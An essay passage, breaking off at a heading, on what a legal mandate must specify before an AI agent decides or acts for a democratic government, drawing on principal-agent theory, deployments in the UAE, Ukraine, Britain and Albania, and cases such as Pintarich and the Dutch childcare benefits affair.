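# What a mandate must specify before an AI agent may act for a democratic government

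## Delegation in representative government and the AI agents now working for it

In delegation, one person or body gives a task or power to another, which then acts in the giver's place. In a representative government, voters elect legislators to write tax law, and legislators authorize officials to assess tax returns. Political scientists call the giver the principal, who may demand an account of how the recipient used the power. They call the recipient the agent, but that word can now also mean software, so "delegate" is the safer term. An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal through several steps and acts on other systems or on people, whereas an ordinary chatbot only produces text for somebody to read.

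A delegate's mandate is everything that authorises and limits what the delegate does: the law behind the power, the instructions, the permissions, the duties and the end date. Most of this already exists for a human official, scattered across statutes, service codes, job descriptions and office habit, but somebody has to write it down for an AI agent.

### The chain from voters to officials

Kaare Strøm's *Delegation and Accountability in Parliamentary Democracies* (2000) gives the standard account of delegation in parliamentary government as a chain of four links. Voters delegate to the members of parliament they elect. Parliament delegates to a prime minister, who stays in office only as long as a majority of members tolerates it. The prime minister delegates to ministers, each with a department, and each minister delegates to the civil servants who work there. Voters choose directly only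 in the first link, and the later choices are made on their behalf.

In the pure form of the model, each delegate also has a single principal, so a civil servant knows whose wishes to follow and a minister cannot exploit disagreements between principals. In the American system, however, voters elect the president and Congress separately, and a federal agency has to answer to both.

Accountability runs along the same links in the opposite direction. For Strøm, a delegate is accountable when he is obliged to act on the principal's behalf and the principal can reward or punish him for how he does it. Accountability has to run this way because everyone in the middle of the chain uses power lent by someone else. A minister refuses a licence with authority lent by parliament, which got it from the voters. A taxpayer whose refund an official wrongly refuses cannot dismiss the official. She can vote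 against a member of parliament, who can help to bring down a prime minister, who can dismiss a minister, who can overrule the official. This works only if every link holds. If the minister cannot find out what the officials did, or can do nothing about it, the voters cannot control the officials, however free the elections are.

### Agency loss and the controls against it

Agency loss is the gap between what the principal would have wanted and what the delegate does. Strøm counts neglect as well as contrary action, so a tax official can cause agency loss by letting files pile up or by refusing claims that the law allows. Losses build up along the chain. As a rough illustration, if the delegate at each of the four links did what the principal wanted 95 times in 100, and the failures were independent, voters would get their way about 81 times in 100.

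Most of these problems come from two kinds of ignorance. With hidden information, the principal does not know how able the delegate is or what he really wants. Economists call the resulting problem adverse selection, since the post may go to exactly the wrong person. With hidden action, the principal cannot see what the delegate does once he has the post. The resulting problem is moral hazard, since a delegate whom nobody watches may slacken or pursue his own aims. A thorough job interview helps with hidden information but not with hidden action.

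Strøm sets out four controls, which he takes from *The Logic of Delegation* (1991), Roderick Kiewiet and Mathew McCubbins's study of the US Congress. Two apply before the delegate acts. Contract design means setting terms under which the delegate benefits from serving the principal, and screening and selection means sorting good candidates from bad before any receives power. Monitoring and reporting requirements apply afterwards, and oblige the delegate to hand over information he might prefer to withhold, such as accounts or answers to parliamentary questions. Institutional checks give a third party, such as a court or an audit office, the power to block or undo the delegate's most serious decisions.

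Parliamentary systems rely on contract design because ministers and their supporting majority mostly belong to the same parties and face the next election together. They rely on screening because a party can watch politicians for years, in committees and junior posts, before trusting them with a department. In Strøm's view, these systems handle hidden action badly. He calls parliamentary government a less certain cure for moral hazard and counts ineffective accountability and a lack of transparency among its faults. He also thought in 2000 that the screening was weakening.

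This matters more when the delegate is a machine, because contract design and screening were both developed for people with careers. A contract in Strøm's sense needs a delegate who wants something that the principal can grant or withhold, and a program has no salary or pension for a department to cut. Screening needs a record of conduct, and a new version of a model may arrive before the old one has built up much of a record. However, a tax office can test a model on ten thousand old files before using it on a current one, which is more testing than a new minister gets. Control therefore seems to depend more on monitoring and institutional checks, the methods on which parliamentary governments have relied least.

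### Systems that advise, decide and act

Many AI systems in public offices exercise no power, and the theory hardly applies to them. A system advises when it gives information or a recommendation to a person who is free to use or ignore it. It decides when its output settles somebody's case without an official choosing the result. It acts when it changes something outside itself, for example by paying money, issuing a document or altering a register. Deciding and acting often go together, but software can decide without acting, as when it rejects an application and leaves a clerk to post the letter, or act without deciding, as when it pays a sum that an official has already approved.

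The question of a mandate arises for AI systems that decide or act, but not for systems that advise. An official who reads a recommendation and signs is still acting under the existing mandate, using a power granted by law on terms set before the software existed, and a court can ask the official for reasons. If a system makes the choice instead, the state may be exercising power over citizens in a form for which nobody has set terms.

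An official who signs four hundred recommendations a day is not choosing very much, so the classification has to depend on how decisions are made in practice. Where nobody has time to read the recommendations, the system is deciding, even if the organisation chart shows an official in that role.

### Where governments have got to

The most ambitious programme is in the United Arab Emirates. In April 2026 its prime minister, Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid, announced that half of the government's sectors and services would move within two years to agentic AI (the industry's term for AI agents) "for autonomous execution and decision-making". Ministers' and directors general's performance reviews over those two years will depend partly on how fast they make the change, according to the official text, Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid unveils framework to deploy agentic AI*. In May the cabinet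 set out who would do what, according to Dubai Media Office's *UAE Cabinet, chaired by Mohammed bin Rashid, approves federal framework*. Each ministry forms a team under its own minister, a first list of services covers citizens, residents, businesses and the general public, and 80,000 federal employees are to be trained.

The UAE launched its first four agents later that month, for tax auditing, procurement, customer service and technical support. They look more modest than the April announcement. According to The National's *UAE launches first batch of AI agents to aid tax audits* (2026), the tax agent improves the verification and review of data, and the customer service agent finds information for human staff. On that description, both are closer to advising than to deciding.

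Individual emirates have gone further. WAM's *UAE harnesses AI to deliver proactive, autonomous government services* (2026) reports that Ajman announced its first trade licence renewal by agentic AI in July, and that Abu Dhabi's TAMM platform renews certain licences before the holder asks. Dubai's electricity and water authority claimed to have turned 16 of its 21 services into "AI-enhanced, autonomous" ones in under 90 days. WAM is the state news agency, so these are the government's own claims, and "AI-enhanced" could cover almost anything.

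Officials have also set some limits. The minister for AI, Omar Al Olama, said the government could not tolerate mistakes in about 30% of services, as Gulf News reported in *UAE reveals AI ‘control tower’ as agents set to run government services*. He called decisions that affect a person's livelihood a red line, and described a central system that logs what every federal agent does. The wording of the target has softened too. According to WAM's *UAE Cabinet, chaired by Mohammed bin Rashid, approves the UAE Government Concierge* (2026), the target in the strategy that the cabinet approved on 25 November is models "supported by" agentic AI in half of operations, services and procedures. Giving officials a good search tool might meet it. At the same meeting, the cabinet reviewed the plan for Mira, a single agent through which all users could reach federal services from March 2027.

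The UAE is not an electoral democracy. Freedom House's *United Arab Emirates* (2026) gives the country 18 points out of 100. The state bans political parties, holds only limited elections to an advisory body, and ultimately leaves all executive, legislative and judicial authority with seven hereditary rulers. Judicial independence scores 0 out of 4, which leaves little of what Strøm means by an institutional check. The programme is good evidence that a state can quickly put AI agents to work on public functions, but it is no evidence about the democratic chain of delegation, because the UAE lacks the first link, from voters to a legislature with power. Ministers answer to those above them for the speed of adoption, and the rulers at the top answer to no electorate.

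Ukraine does have that link, although martial law prevented the national elections due in 2023 and 2024. Its state services portal, Diia, gained an AI assistant in 2025. In *Diia.AI*, Mykhailo Fedorov, the minister responsible at the time, presented it as the first national AI agent to provide services inside a chat as well as answer questions. The office of the President of Ukraine confirmed that the first such service was a certificate of income. The ministry's chief AI officer told RBC-Ukraine, in *Ukraine eyes AI agents that offer government services to citizens automatically*, that the assistant could then give guidance on more than 150 services and complete one. The income certificate presumably repeats what the state's registers already hold, so the assistant had hardly anything to decide. A later version for phones, described in the Ministry of Digital Transformation's *Diia.AI on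 mobile*, adds the payment of traffic fines and certificates of residence. The ministry still labelled it an open beta, or public test.

Britain has deliberately kept to giving people information rather than acting on their cases. The Government Digital Service (GDS) officially launched GOV.UK Chat on 14 May 2026, after a quiet release in March. It answers plain-language questions from the government's roughly 80,000 pages of guidance, and DSIT, the responsible department, records that it should use only GOV.UK content. GDS's *Answers in seconds, 24/7* (2026) reports that by the launch it had handled more than 15,000 questions from over 7,800 people, with tax among the subjects in most demand. GDS's listed safeguards include that the system "does not attempt to provide advice". Someone who asks how to reclaim overpaid tax gets an explanation and a link, but must still make the claim to the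 tax authority. A wrong answer may give that person grounds for complaint, but it is not a use of government power against them.

That restraint may not last. The AI company Anthropic is working with the British government on an assistant for jobseekers, which it describes as an agentic system that guides people through official processes as well as answering questions. In the United States, the trade outlet PYMNTS reports that more than half of federal agencies are planning pilots with AI agents, while fewer than a third have a framework for overseeing them and fewer than a third have a documented procedure for switching them off. A pilot commits an agency to very little, so these figures are better evidence that agencies are doing things in the wrong order than that agents have already caused harm.

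### An example, and what its mandate must settle

The refund agent is a hypothetical AI agent in the national tax office of a parliamentary democracy. It decides 2 million tax refund claims a year, about 5,500 a day, and pays the ones it approves.

Strøm's vocabulary fits the refund agent fairly well. Hidden information is the tax office's uncertainty about how the agent will treat a claim unlike any in the tests. Hidden action arises because no team of officials can read 5,500 decisions a day. The agency loss differs from when clerks did the work. Several hundred clerks make different mistakes, many of them isolated, whereas a model that misapplies a rule will do so in every claim to which the rule applies. An error in one claim out of a thousand would affect 2,000 claims a year, and these might well all come from the same sort of claimant.

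A mandate for the refund agent has to answer these questions:

1. Who holds the power when the refund agent refuses a claim, and which named official answers for the refusal?
2. What must the law say before the tax office may use an AI agent for this at all?
3. How much discretion, meaning choice without asking anybody, does the refund agent get, and which claims must it pass to an official?
4. How do lawyers and engineers turn the statute into instructions, and into technical permissions that hold when the instructions fail?
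5. What notice and reasons does a claimant receive, and when can she put her case to a human being?
6. Who watches the refund agent's decisions, and where do complaints go?
7. May the refund agent pass work to other systems, and whose instructions prevail when the vendor's differ from the tax office's?
8. When does the power lapse, what happens to it when the vendor changes the model, and how does the tax office take it back?

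## Who holds the power when a machine acts

When the refund agent refuses a claim, a taxpayer goes without money that she believes the state owes her, and somebody must have had the power to refuse it. The tax office can delegate that power to a clerk, but it may not be able to delegate it to software. An office can give a task to almost anything, whereas whether it can give something a legal power depends on what a delegate has to be. Political scientists, philosophers and judges disagree about that.

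### The six assumptions of the principal-agent model

Strøm's chain applies a general model that economists developed in the 1970s for relationships such as that between an insurer and its customers. In 2005 the political scientist Gary Miller reviewed how his discipline had used the model and listed its six core assumptions. In *Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025), Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr go through Miller's list and conclude that all six apply when a government deploys AI, although their own commentary supports a more mixed verdict.

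One assumption needs no adjustment. The delegate's actions must make a difference to the principal, and the refund agent pays out public money.

Three other assumptions only partly hold. One is hidden action, meaning that the principal cannot fully observe what the agent does. Wuttke and colleagues think AI makes this problem worse because even trained administrators find deep-learning systems hard to audit. But a tax office, as principal, can log every file its refund agent opens and every payment it makes, which no office could do with its clerks. Even with a complete record, the office might not know why the agent treated two similar claims differently.

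The model also has a single principal who sets the terms. Ministers and senior administrators fill this role because they sign the contracts and define the scope of the system's authority. The three authors add that these officials also determine, "in principle", who is accountable. The qualification is fair, because the company that trained the AI system shaped its behaviour long before the tax office gave it any instructions.

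In Miller's account, the principal also has bargaining power and can make the agent a take-it-or-leave-it offer. The refund agent cannot bargain with the tax office, but its vendor can, and the office's position weakens with every experienced clerk it lets go. Wuttke and colleagues connect this to a wider dilemma of competence and control, in which a principal looks for a capable delegate, but a much more capable one is hard to monitor or overrule.

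The remaining two assumptions fail. The model assumes that delegates are self-interested, but AI systems lack intentions, as Wuttke and colleagues accept. They argue, correctly, that biased training data, errors in building the system or a vague objective can still cause agency loss. However, the model's main remedy is incentives, which, like Strøm's contracts, do not influence a program.

The assumption of shared knowledge and rationality fails for the same reason. The principal is supposed to work out from the contract what a rational, self-interested delegate will do. Wuttke and colleagues say that unfamiliar situations complicate this reasoning when the delegate is an AI system, because managers may know the system's goal but not how it will behave. For an agent that runs on a language model, "complicate" seems too mild, because nobody can deduce its conduct from the terms of a mandate.

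The theory therefore describes the danger well but offers little help with the remedy. An AI agent can be a delegate in the limited sense that it receives a task and may carry it out badly. Whether it can also be a link in the chain from voters to officials, which is the sense that matters to a democracy, is a question about authority.

### Authority without anyone to blame

In *Leviathan* (1651), Thomas Hobbes gave the classic account of acting in another's name. He separated the author, who owns an action, from the actor, who performs it. If the author has given the actor authority, the actor's promises bind the author as if the author had made them. Hobbes's subjects authorise a sovereign and so own everything he does, which leaves them no grounds for complaint.

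Hobbes wrote that a person, such as a master or an overseer, can act for a hospital or a bridge, though the hospital or bridge cannot authorise that person itself. He had no reason to consider a thing acting for a person, but little in the bare idea of authorisation excludes it. If authority means only that somebody entitled to act has agreed in advance to accept the result as their own, a minister can accept a program's output in the same way.

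Hanna Pitkin found this account of representation far too thin. In *The Concept of Representation* (1967) she pointed out that if only the initial authorisation matters, nothing a representative does afterwards can make him a bad one. She contrasted this with the view that a representative is someone who must answer at the end for what he did. She thought this view was equally formal, because it gives him no guidance on what to do in the meantime, and she argued that he must act in the interests of the represented and respond to them. Still, the two formal views together make a reasonable minimum, which is that the represented must have authorised their representative and must be able to call him to account.

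An AI agent can meet the requirement of authorisation. Parliament can pass a statute, and a minister can sign a mandate under it.

It is harder to hold the refund agent accountable. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (Rost, 2026) uses the political scientist Mark Bovens's division of accountability into transparency, answerability and the possibility of sanctions. The agent might do well on transparency, since the office can record everything it does. On answerability it might look better than it is, because anyone can ask why it refused a claim and get a fluent reply, which may or may not describe what produced the refusal. It fails on sanctions, because voters cannot vote it out and a minister who dismisses it has only switched off a program. If the agent makes mistakes, the office should retrain it or change vendors, but these are repairs. A sanction deters someone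 who knows about it and wants to avoid it, and it shows the person wronged that someone has been punished.

For errors inside the software, it is fair to argue that blame is only a means to good administration and that citizens lose nothing if repairs work better. But people make the choices around the software, such as putting it into service after poor test results or ignoring six months of complaints, and they can blame a machine that seems to hold the power. The chain therefore needs to end with a person, and the law has to connect that person to what the machine does.

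### A tool in the official's hand

Lawyers can connect a machine's act to an official's power in three ways. They can treat the machine as the official's tool, as a subordinate acting in the minister's name, or as the source of an output that a statute turns into an official decision.

In *Regulating by Robot* (2017), Cary Coglianese and David Lehr gave the best-known version of the view that the machine is a tool, comparing machine-learning systems with measuring instruments. An inspector who closes a restaurant because a thermometer shows that the restaurant's refrigerator is too warm has not delegated anything to the thermometer. She chose it, she knows what it measures, and the law specifies what she should do about the reading.

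*Assessing Automated Administration* (Coglianese and Lai, 2022) applies a similar approach to systems that replace human judgment altogether, and finds no intrinsic barrier to them in American law. Congress may delegate lawmaking power only if it supplies an "intelligible principle" to guide its use. Courts have accepted principles as vague as the public interest, but a machine-learning system needs a mathematically precise objective, so on this argument automation could make government more accountable. American courts also dislike delegation to private bodies, mainly because those bodies may serve their own interests. Coglianese and Lai reply that an algorithm only optimises the objectives its operators give it.

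Both arguments are weaker for AI agents than for the systems Coglianese and Lai had in mind. Mathematical precision fairly describes a model trained to predict one thing, such as which factories are breaking water pollution rules. The refund agent works from instructions in ordinary language, and "Pay claims that satisfy the Act" is no more precise than the Act itself. Even if the software has no self-interest, its vendor does. Coglianese and Lai make their own conclusion depend on operators who act responsibly and a government that actively supervises them.

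Ryan Calo and Danielle Citron object to the tool view from another direction in *The Automated Administrative State* (2021). Legislatures give agencies wide powers because agencies have expertise and can respond to changing conditions. An agency that buys a system its staff cannot explain or adjust has given up both, and with them the reason for having the power. Calo and Citron point to American lawsuits over benefits and other rights that revealed results no one could make sense of. They would still allow the technology, but they expect agencies to use it in ways that build up their own knowledge.

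I think this objection defeats the thermometer comparison for many systems but not for all.

An inspector can check a thermometer in iced water and throw it away if it is wrong. The refund agent is a tool in the same sense only if someone in the tax office can tell when it is broken and has the authority to stop using it.

### A subordinate in the minister's name

English law has long let one person's decision count as another's. In 1943 the Court of Appeal heard a case brought by Carltona, a company whose food factory the government had requisitioned in wartime. An assistant secretary had signed the notice, and the company complained that nobody at the top of the ministry had considered the matter personally. Lord Greene replied that ministers have more functions than they could perform in person, so constitutionally the decision of a responsible official is the minister's own. He added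 that a minister who gave important work to someone too junior to do it competently would have to answer for it in Parliament.

The Carltona principle is attractive for automation because it needs no new statute, and part of Lord Greene's reasoning applies well to software. A minister who hands 2 million claims to badly tested software can answer to Parliament for that choice, just as for a badly chosen official. But Lord Greene was talking about responsible officials, and the refund agent is not one. Such officials have rank and training, can be disciplined, and can warn the minister when something is going wrong.

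An Australian tax case shows what can happen when a computer-generated letter announces a decision that no official has made. In late 2014 Joseph Pintarich owed the Australian Taxation Office about A$1.16 million, including some A$335,000 in interest for late payment. His accountant asked the office to cancel the interest. An officer in Hobart, who had authority to act in the Deputy Commissioner's name, discussed the debt with both men and then entered some details into a program that produced letters from templates. He did not read the letter before it went out. It contained an agreement to accept a lump sum of A$839,115.43, "inclusive of" estimated interest, by 30 January 2015. Pintarich showed it to his bank, borrowed money and paid on time. The office later maintained that the officer had never decided to cancel the interest, and in 2016 it cancelled only a small part.

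In *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), two of the three appeal judges in the Federal Court of Australia sided with the tax office. They agreed with Pintarich about what the letter naturally meant. But they held that a decision to cancel the interest needs both a mental process of reaching a conclusion and an outward expression of it, and here there was only the letter. They accepted that this might seem unfair and thought such cases were unlikely to arise very often. According to Sladen Legal's *ATO Decision Impact Statement on Pintarich*, Pintarich failed to get a further appeal before the High Court, and the tax office regards the majority's test as consistent with earlier authority.

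That test is a serious problem for the tool view of the refund agent. If the agent is only an instrument, there is no decision until an official reaches a conclusion about the claim, and at 5,500 claims a day no official does. The office could pay a claimant, change its mind two years later and argue that it had never decided anything. A refusal would not be a decision either, so where the law allows appeals only against decisions, the claimant might be unable to appeal.

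The Carltona principle does not make the arrangement valid either. It allows an official's conclusion to count as the minister's, but it still requires someone to reach a conclusion. The Hobart officer was already acting in a superior's name, and the judges looked for a conclusion by the Deputy Commissioner or any of his delegates and found none.

The program in Hobart only filled in a template, so the court did not rule on a system that had weighed a taxpayer's claim. The majority also said that its account of what counts as a decision was general and might not suit every issue. Another court could therefore distinguish the case, but a tax office would be unwise to rely on that when making 2 million decisions a year.

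Justice Kerr dissented. The officer had the authority, had the request in front of him and meant to send a letter. Kerr thought this was the same as if the officer had dictated the letter and signed the typist's faulty version without checking it, and that officials cannot disown a decision by explaining that they had something else in mind. He would have asked whether the conduct fell within the agency's normal practices and whether the world at large would take the outward act for a decision. On that test, people can ignore a tax demand from a dog catcher, but not one that the tax office has produced in its usual way.

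Kerr also wrote that the expectation of a human mental process "may be rapidly becoming an artefact of the past", because government departments already used software to make decisions in bulk. For the same reason, he doubted that cases like Pintarich's would stay rare. His approach is better for claimants, because the refund agent's letters would bind the tax office from the first day. But it only establishes which institution is bound, not which person is accountable.

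### Decisions by force of statute

A legislature can avoid the argument about mental processes by passing a law that attributes a computer program's decisions to an official. Section 495A of Australia's Migration Act 1958 lets the minister arrange for computer programs under the minister's control to make decisions that the minister has power to make, and treats the minister as having made them. Kerr cited a comparable provision on the registration of business names.

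Section 2 of Britain's Social Security Act 1998 openly allows a decision that belongs to the Secretary of State to be made by an official acting under his authority or by "a computer for whose operation such an officer is responsible". Nobody has to consider the individual case, but someone must be responsible for the computer. That person may be a contractor where a contractor could have made the decision. The fact that Parliament passed the section suggests some doubt about whether Carltona extends to computers, but legislatures often legislate just to be safe.

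Provisions of this kind fix the defect in *Pintarich* by giving the claimant a decision she can rely on or appeal. They do less for accountability, because they treat a minister as having made 2 million decisions when the minister made none of them. Section 495B of the Australian Act is a partial safeguard. It lets the minister substitute a decision more favourable to the applicant if the program was not working correctly, but somebody has to notice the fault first. The phrase "under the minister's control" could also describe almost everything that happens in a department. The British wording is the better starting point for a mandate because it puts an officer between the minister and the machine.

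### The minister without a ministry

Albania has gone furthest in giving a machine the title of an office-holder. In September 2025 its prime minister, Edi Rama, presented Diella, an AI system with the face and voice of the actor Anila Bisha, as a minister who would rid public procurement of corruption. The state's information agency built Diella with Microsoft and OpenAI technology, according to Pérez (2026), in *Ministra albanesa creada con IA para combatir la corrupción*, and it began as a virtual assistant on the government's online portal. Rama recommended the technology to the New York Times by saying that it has no friends, does not accept coffee and does not fear reprisals, in an interview recalled in Ta Nea's *Δικαστικές περιπέτειες για την πρώτη AI υπουργό* (2026), but nobody can hold a minister to account if it fears no reprisals.

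Diella never legally joined the cabinet. The German broadcaster DW found that the 16-member list the president approved on 15 September 2025 did not include it. The decree instead made Rama responsible for the "establishment and functioning of the virtual minister".

Thirty-nine opposition deputies asked the Constitutional Court to strike out the provisions on Diella. The Court rejected their request on procedural grounds on 8 October 2026, without examining the merits, and published its reasons on 9 November. It found that the provisions concerned only the prime minister and set no general rule it could review, and that the deputies had not shown an intrusion on any of their own powers.

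Albania's Constitutional Court found that Diella has no legal personality, cannot act independently and serves as an instrument for processing procurement data faster, according to Radio Nacional's *Rrëzimi i kërkesës për shfuqizimin e "Diellës", Kushtetuesja zbardh vendimin* (2026). The Court held that no technological system can create, expand, transfer or replace the powers that the law gives to public bodies and officials. It said they always remain responsible for what they do through AI and cannot use the technology as an excuse. It also called for a clear legal basis, human oversight and a way to suspend a system if its data may have been manipulated or compromised.

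This is the tool view, with conditions that partly answer Calo and Citron's objection. The court dismissed the case on other grounds, so the view's force in later cases is uncertain. Two judges, Marsida Xhaferllari and Asim Vokshi, wanted to go further. *Zbardhet vendimi për “Diellën”, Kushtetuesja* (2026) reports their argument that a minister must be a natural person who bears political and legal responsibility, and that presenting a program as a minister was more than a matter of image.

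The decrees remain in force, so Diella keeps its title, but the title itself carries no power. An Albanian IT expert told DW that there was no public evidence that Diella had become an autonomous decision-maker. The project was meant to clean up tenders, but the agency that developed it is under investigation over alleged bid-rigging, according to ABC Color's *Escándalo de corrupción salpica a Diella, la ministra creada con IA* (2026). In the same month, Rama told the UN General Assembly that his government had created Diella to make the state more accountable, according to the headline of Zëri's *Rama* (2026).

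Bisha has sued the government and Rama, the only parties she could sue, over the use of her face and voice, which she says she had licensed for the portal's assistant and not for a minister. By March 2026 a Tirana court had refused to suspend Diella immediately but had let the case proceed.

### Who answers, and how late

A claimant wronged by the refund agent has the same targets. Legal liability gives her the most direct remedy, since a tribunal can overturn the refusal and order the office to pay. But it works case by case, and only for people who appeal. If the agent wrongly refuses 2,000 claims of €150 each, very few claimants may bother to appeal.

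Ministerial responsibility is better suited to patterns like this. The minister has to explain to parliament what went wrong, put it right and, in a bad enough case, resign. This depends on somebody reporting the problem to the minister, or to parliament if the minister would prefer not to tell it. Elections are the last check, and every few years voters judge a government on tax refunds together with everything else it has done.

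The Dutch childcare benefits affair tested all of these. For more than a decade, until 2019, the Dutch tax office wrongly treated many parents as fraudsters or demanded that they repay a whole year's childcare benefit over small shortfalls and missing papers. Tens of thousands of families suffered, and some owed tens of thousands of euros. A risk-scoring model helped select applications for checking, and the Dutch data protection authority found in 2020 that the office had used applicants' nationality as an indicator. Officials still made the decisions, and the harsh repayment rule came from the office's reading of the statute, so the affair shows little about AI agents. It does show how a working parliamentary democracy responds when a tax office wrongs many people in the same way.

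Legal liability failed first, since the highest administrative court upheld the all-or-nothing repayments until October 2019. In March 2017, a legal adviser inside the benefits office wrote that the office had acted wrongly towards one group of parents and ought to compensate them. That August, the National Ombudsman criticised the office's treatment of more than 200 families. Members of parliament and journalists pressed for answers for years, but the adviser's memo came to light only in 2020.

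Ministerial responsibility did work in the end. The junior finance minister resigned in December 2019. A year later a parliamentary committee published *Unprecedented Injustice*, which criticised the courts and parliament as well as the government, and on 15 January 2021 the whole cabinet resigned. But Prime Minister Mark Rutte's party gained a seat in the March election, and in January 2022 he led a new government.

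Nearly four years passed between the adviser's memo and the cabinet's resignation, long enough for the refund agent to decide more than 7 million claims. A cabinet's resignation is a severe sanction and may well make later ministers more careful, but it cannot be the main protection against a machine that repeats its mistakes 5,500 times a day. The adviser, who was near the bottom of the Dutch chain, knew in 2017 that something was wrong. She or he could write a memo but had no power to stop the recoveries.

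### The responsible officer

The first field of a mandate should therefore name a responsible officer, the human official in whose power the AI agent acts and who answers for it. For the refund agent, the field might read:

> The Director of Refunds holds the power to decide refund claims. Every decision the refund agent issues is the Director's decision, whether or not she has seen it. She may stop the agent at any time, for all claims or for some, without anyone's consent, and may replace any of its decisions. She answers to the minister for the agent's conduct. A named deputy has the same powers in her absence.

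A clause in the mandate that treats every decision by the agent as the responsible official's own needs a basis in statute, for the reasons given in *Pintarich*. An internal document cannot turn a conclusion that nobody reached into a decision in law.

The field needs a name as well as a job title, because making only "the department" responsible leaves no individual responsible. The person named should be an official, even though the British Act allows a vendor's employee, because a minister can discipline an official and a parliamentary committee can easily call one to give evidence. Lord Greene's remark about junior officials also applies here. If the Director is too junior to stop a system that the minister has publicly announced, the minister has picked the wrong person and should have to explain why.

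The official responsible for an agent could become a scapegoat. She cannot read 5,500 decisions a day, and it seems unjust to blame her for a refusal she never saw. Madeleine Clare Elish has called this sort of position a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the impact of a crash, because the nearest human takes the blame for a system they had little control over. This danger is why anyone responsible for the agent must also have the power to stop it.

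It also affects what she should answer for. She owes the claimant a correction whenever the agent gets a claim wrong, but she should not lose her job over an individual error. She should face discipline if she put the agent to work without proper tests, ignored signs that it was failing, or knew it was failing and let it run. The minister remains answerable for choosing her, for the staff and information she gets, and for the decision to use an agent at all.

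An unlimited power to stop the agent also has drawbacks. If the Director halts it on a false alarm, thousands of people wait longer for their refunds, and an anxious official might do this too often. But a late refund is usually easier to put right than a wrongful refusal that the claimant never challenges, so the mandate should let her stop the agent first and justify it afterwards. The mandate could reasonably require her to record what she found and get a second official's agreement before restarting it.

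## What the enabling law must say

The Director of Refunds can answer for the refund agent's decisions only if a statute makes them hers. Her own power to decide claims also comes from a statute, parliament's tax act. The mandate therefore rests on an enabling law, which is a statute, or a rule made under one, that permits somebody to exercise a public power in a given way.

An enabling law for an AI agent has to define the power and also permit a machine to use it. Courts have about a century of case law on how precisely a legislature must define a power. Permitting a machine to use one is a newer problem, and Germany, Austria and Australia have each dealt with it differently.

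### The American test

Article I of the United States Constitution gives all federal legislative power to Congress, and the courts infer that Congress may not give it away. Congress still lets agencies write thousands of binding rules, so the Supreme Court has had to decide when a grant of power is too loose. Its test comes from *J.W. Hampton, Jr. & Co. v. United States* (1928). Congress had let the president adjust import duties to equalise the costs of producing goods at home and abroad. An importer challenged the law after President Coolidge raised the duty on barium dioxide from four cents a pound to six. Chief Justice Taft upheld the law because it gave the president an "intelligible principle" to follow.

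The test is easy to pass. The Court has used it to strike down grants of power to the government in only two cases, both in 1935 and both about the same New Deal statute. Several justices have wanted a stricter test, and *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025) gave them a chance to adopt one. Congress had told the Federal Communications Commission to charge telecoms companies for a fund that subsidises service for poor households, rural areas, schools and libraries, but had set no rate or ceiling. The Court upheld the scheme by six votes to three. Justice Kagan, writing for the Court, asked whether Congress had made clear the general policy the agency must pursue and the limits of its authority, and said that greater power requires more guidance. She read the word "sufficient" in the statute as barring the agency from collecting more than the subsidies needed. The three dissenters, led by Justice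 Gorsuch, thought Congress had given away its power to tax.

A refund statute would easily pass the intelligible principle test, since tax acts fix rates, deadlines and required proof in far more detail than most acts do. But the test concerns what Congress tells the delegate, not what the delegate is, so a court could find an intelligible principle in an act without deciding whether a program may apply it.

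Under the reasoning of *Whitman v. American Trucking Associations* (2001), a tax office cannot repair a vague statute by writing careful instructions for its AI agent. In that case, a lower court had found part of the Clean Air Act too vague and invited the Environmental Protection Agency to save it by adopting a narrower reading. Justice Scalia replied for the Supreme Court that an agency that chooses its own limits is already using the power that Congress was not allowed to give.

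The Court requires clearer authorization when an agency claims unusually broad power, under what it calls the major questions doctrine. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), it held that the agency needed "clear congressional authorization" to shift electricity generation away from coal under a little-used section of the Clean Air Act, because the step had great economic and political significance. A year later it used similar reasoning against the cancellation of some $430 billion of student debt. Deciding refund claims is not a step of that kind, but a government might be taking one if it moved half its services to AI agents, as the United Arab Emirates plans to do, and relied on existing statutes for permission. However, those cases were about what an agency may do to the outside world, not how it processes its files, so government lawyers could argue that using AI agents is an internal change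 the doctrine doesn't cover.

### Content, purpose and extent

The German constitution is stricter in its wording. Article 80(1) of the Basic Law lets parliament authorise the federal government, a federal minister or the state governments to make regulations, but the statute itself must specify the content, purpose and extent of the authority. The framers wrote this in 1949 with the Weimar Republic in mind. Its parliaments had repeatedly let governments legislate by decree, and in March 1933 the last of them gave Hitler's cabinet power to legislate without parliament. The Federal Constitutional Court has read the article as requiring foreseeability, which means citizens must be able to tell from the statute in which cases the government will use the power, with what aim, and what its regulations may contain. The court considers the whole statute and its history when it applies this test,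 so the rule is less strict than its wording suggests. It also expects parliament to settle essential matters itself, especially those that touch basic rights.

Governments rarely want to list automated decisions in a statute, because the list would soon be out of date. They would rather let a minister draw it up by regulation. But in Germany, a clause that only allowed the minister to "permit AI agents to decide cases" would be hard to defend, because nobody could tell from it whether the agents would decide parking permits or asylum claims.

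European data protection law already pushes governments towards legislating. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation restricts decisions that have legal effects and rest solely on automated processing, unless the person consents, a contract requires them, or a law authorises them and sets safeguards. A tax office has no contract with its taxpayers and cannot realistically ask 2 million of them for consent, so it needs a law that authorises such decisions.

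Germany's general rule on fully automated administrative decisions is section 35a of its Administrative Procedure Act. As it took effect in 2017, it allows such decisions only where a legal rule permits them and the authority has neither discretion nor a margin of judgment. Discretion is a choice about what to do once the legal conditions are met, and a margin of judgment is some latitude in deciding whether a vague condition is met. The permission may come from a regulation or a by-law, so parliament does not have to grant it directly.

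The ban on discretion is a simple safeguard, but it also removes much of the reason for buying an AI agent. If the law leaves no choice, an ordinary program can apply it more cheaply and with the same result every time. A language model might still be useful where the law is rigid but the facts are messy, for instance to read photographs of crumpled receipts.

Section 35a would not govern a German refund agent, because the Administrative Procedure Act does not cover tax procedure. Section 155(4) of the Fiscal Code, from the same reform, lets tax offices assess tax entirely by machine unless something about the case gives reason for an official to handle it. An entry in the return's free-text box counts as such a reason. This looks like a better rule for a tax office, because it automates the millions of routine cases and still sends unusual ones to an official.

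A bill in the Bayerischer Landtag, Bavaria's state parliament, would reverse the default in section 35a. It would let authorities use fully automatic procedures and artificial intelligence unless other rules forbid it, so somebody would have to justify each exception rather than each use.

### Austria's power in reserve

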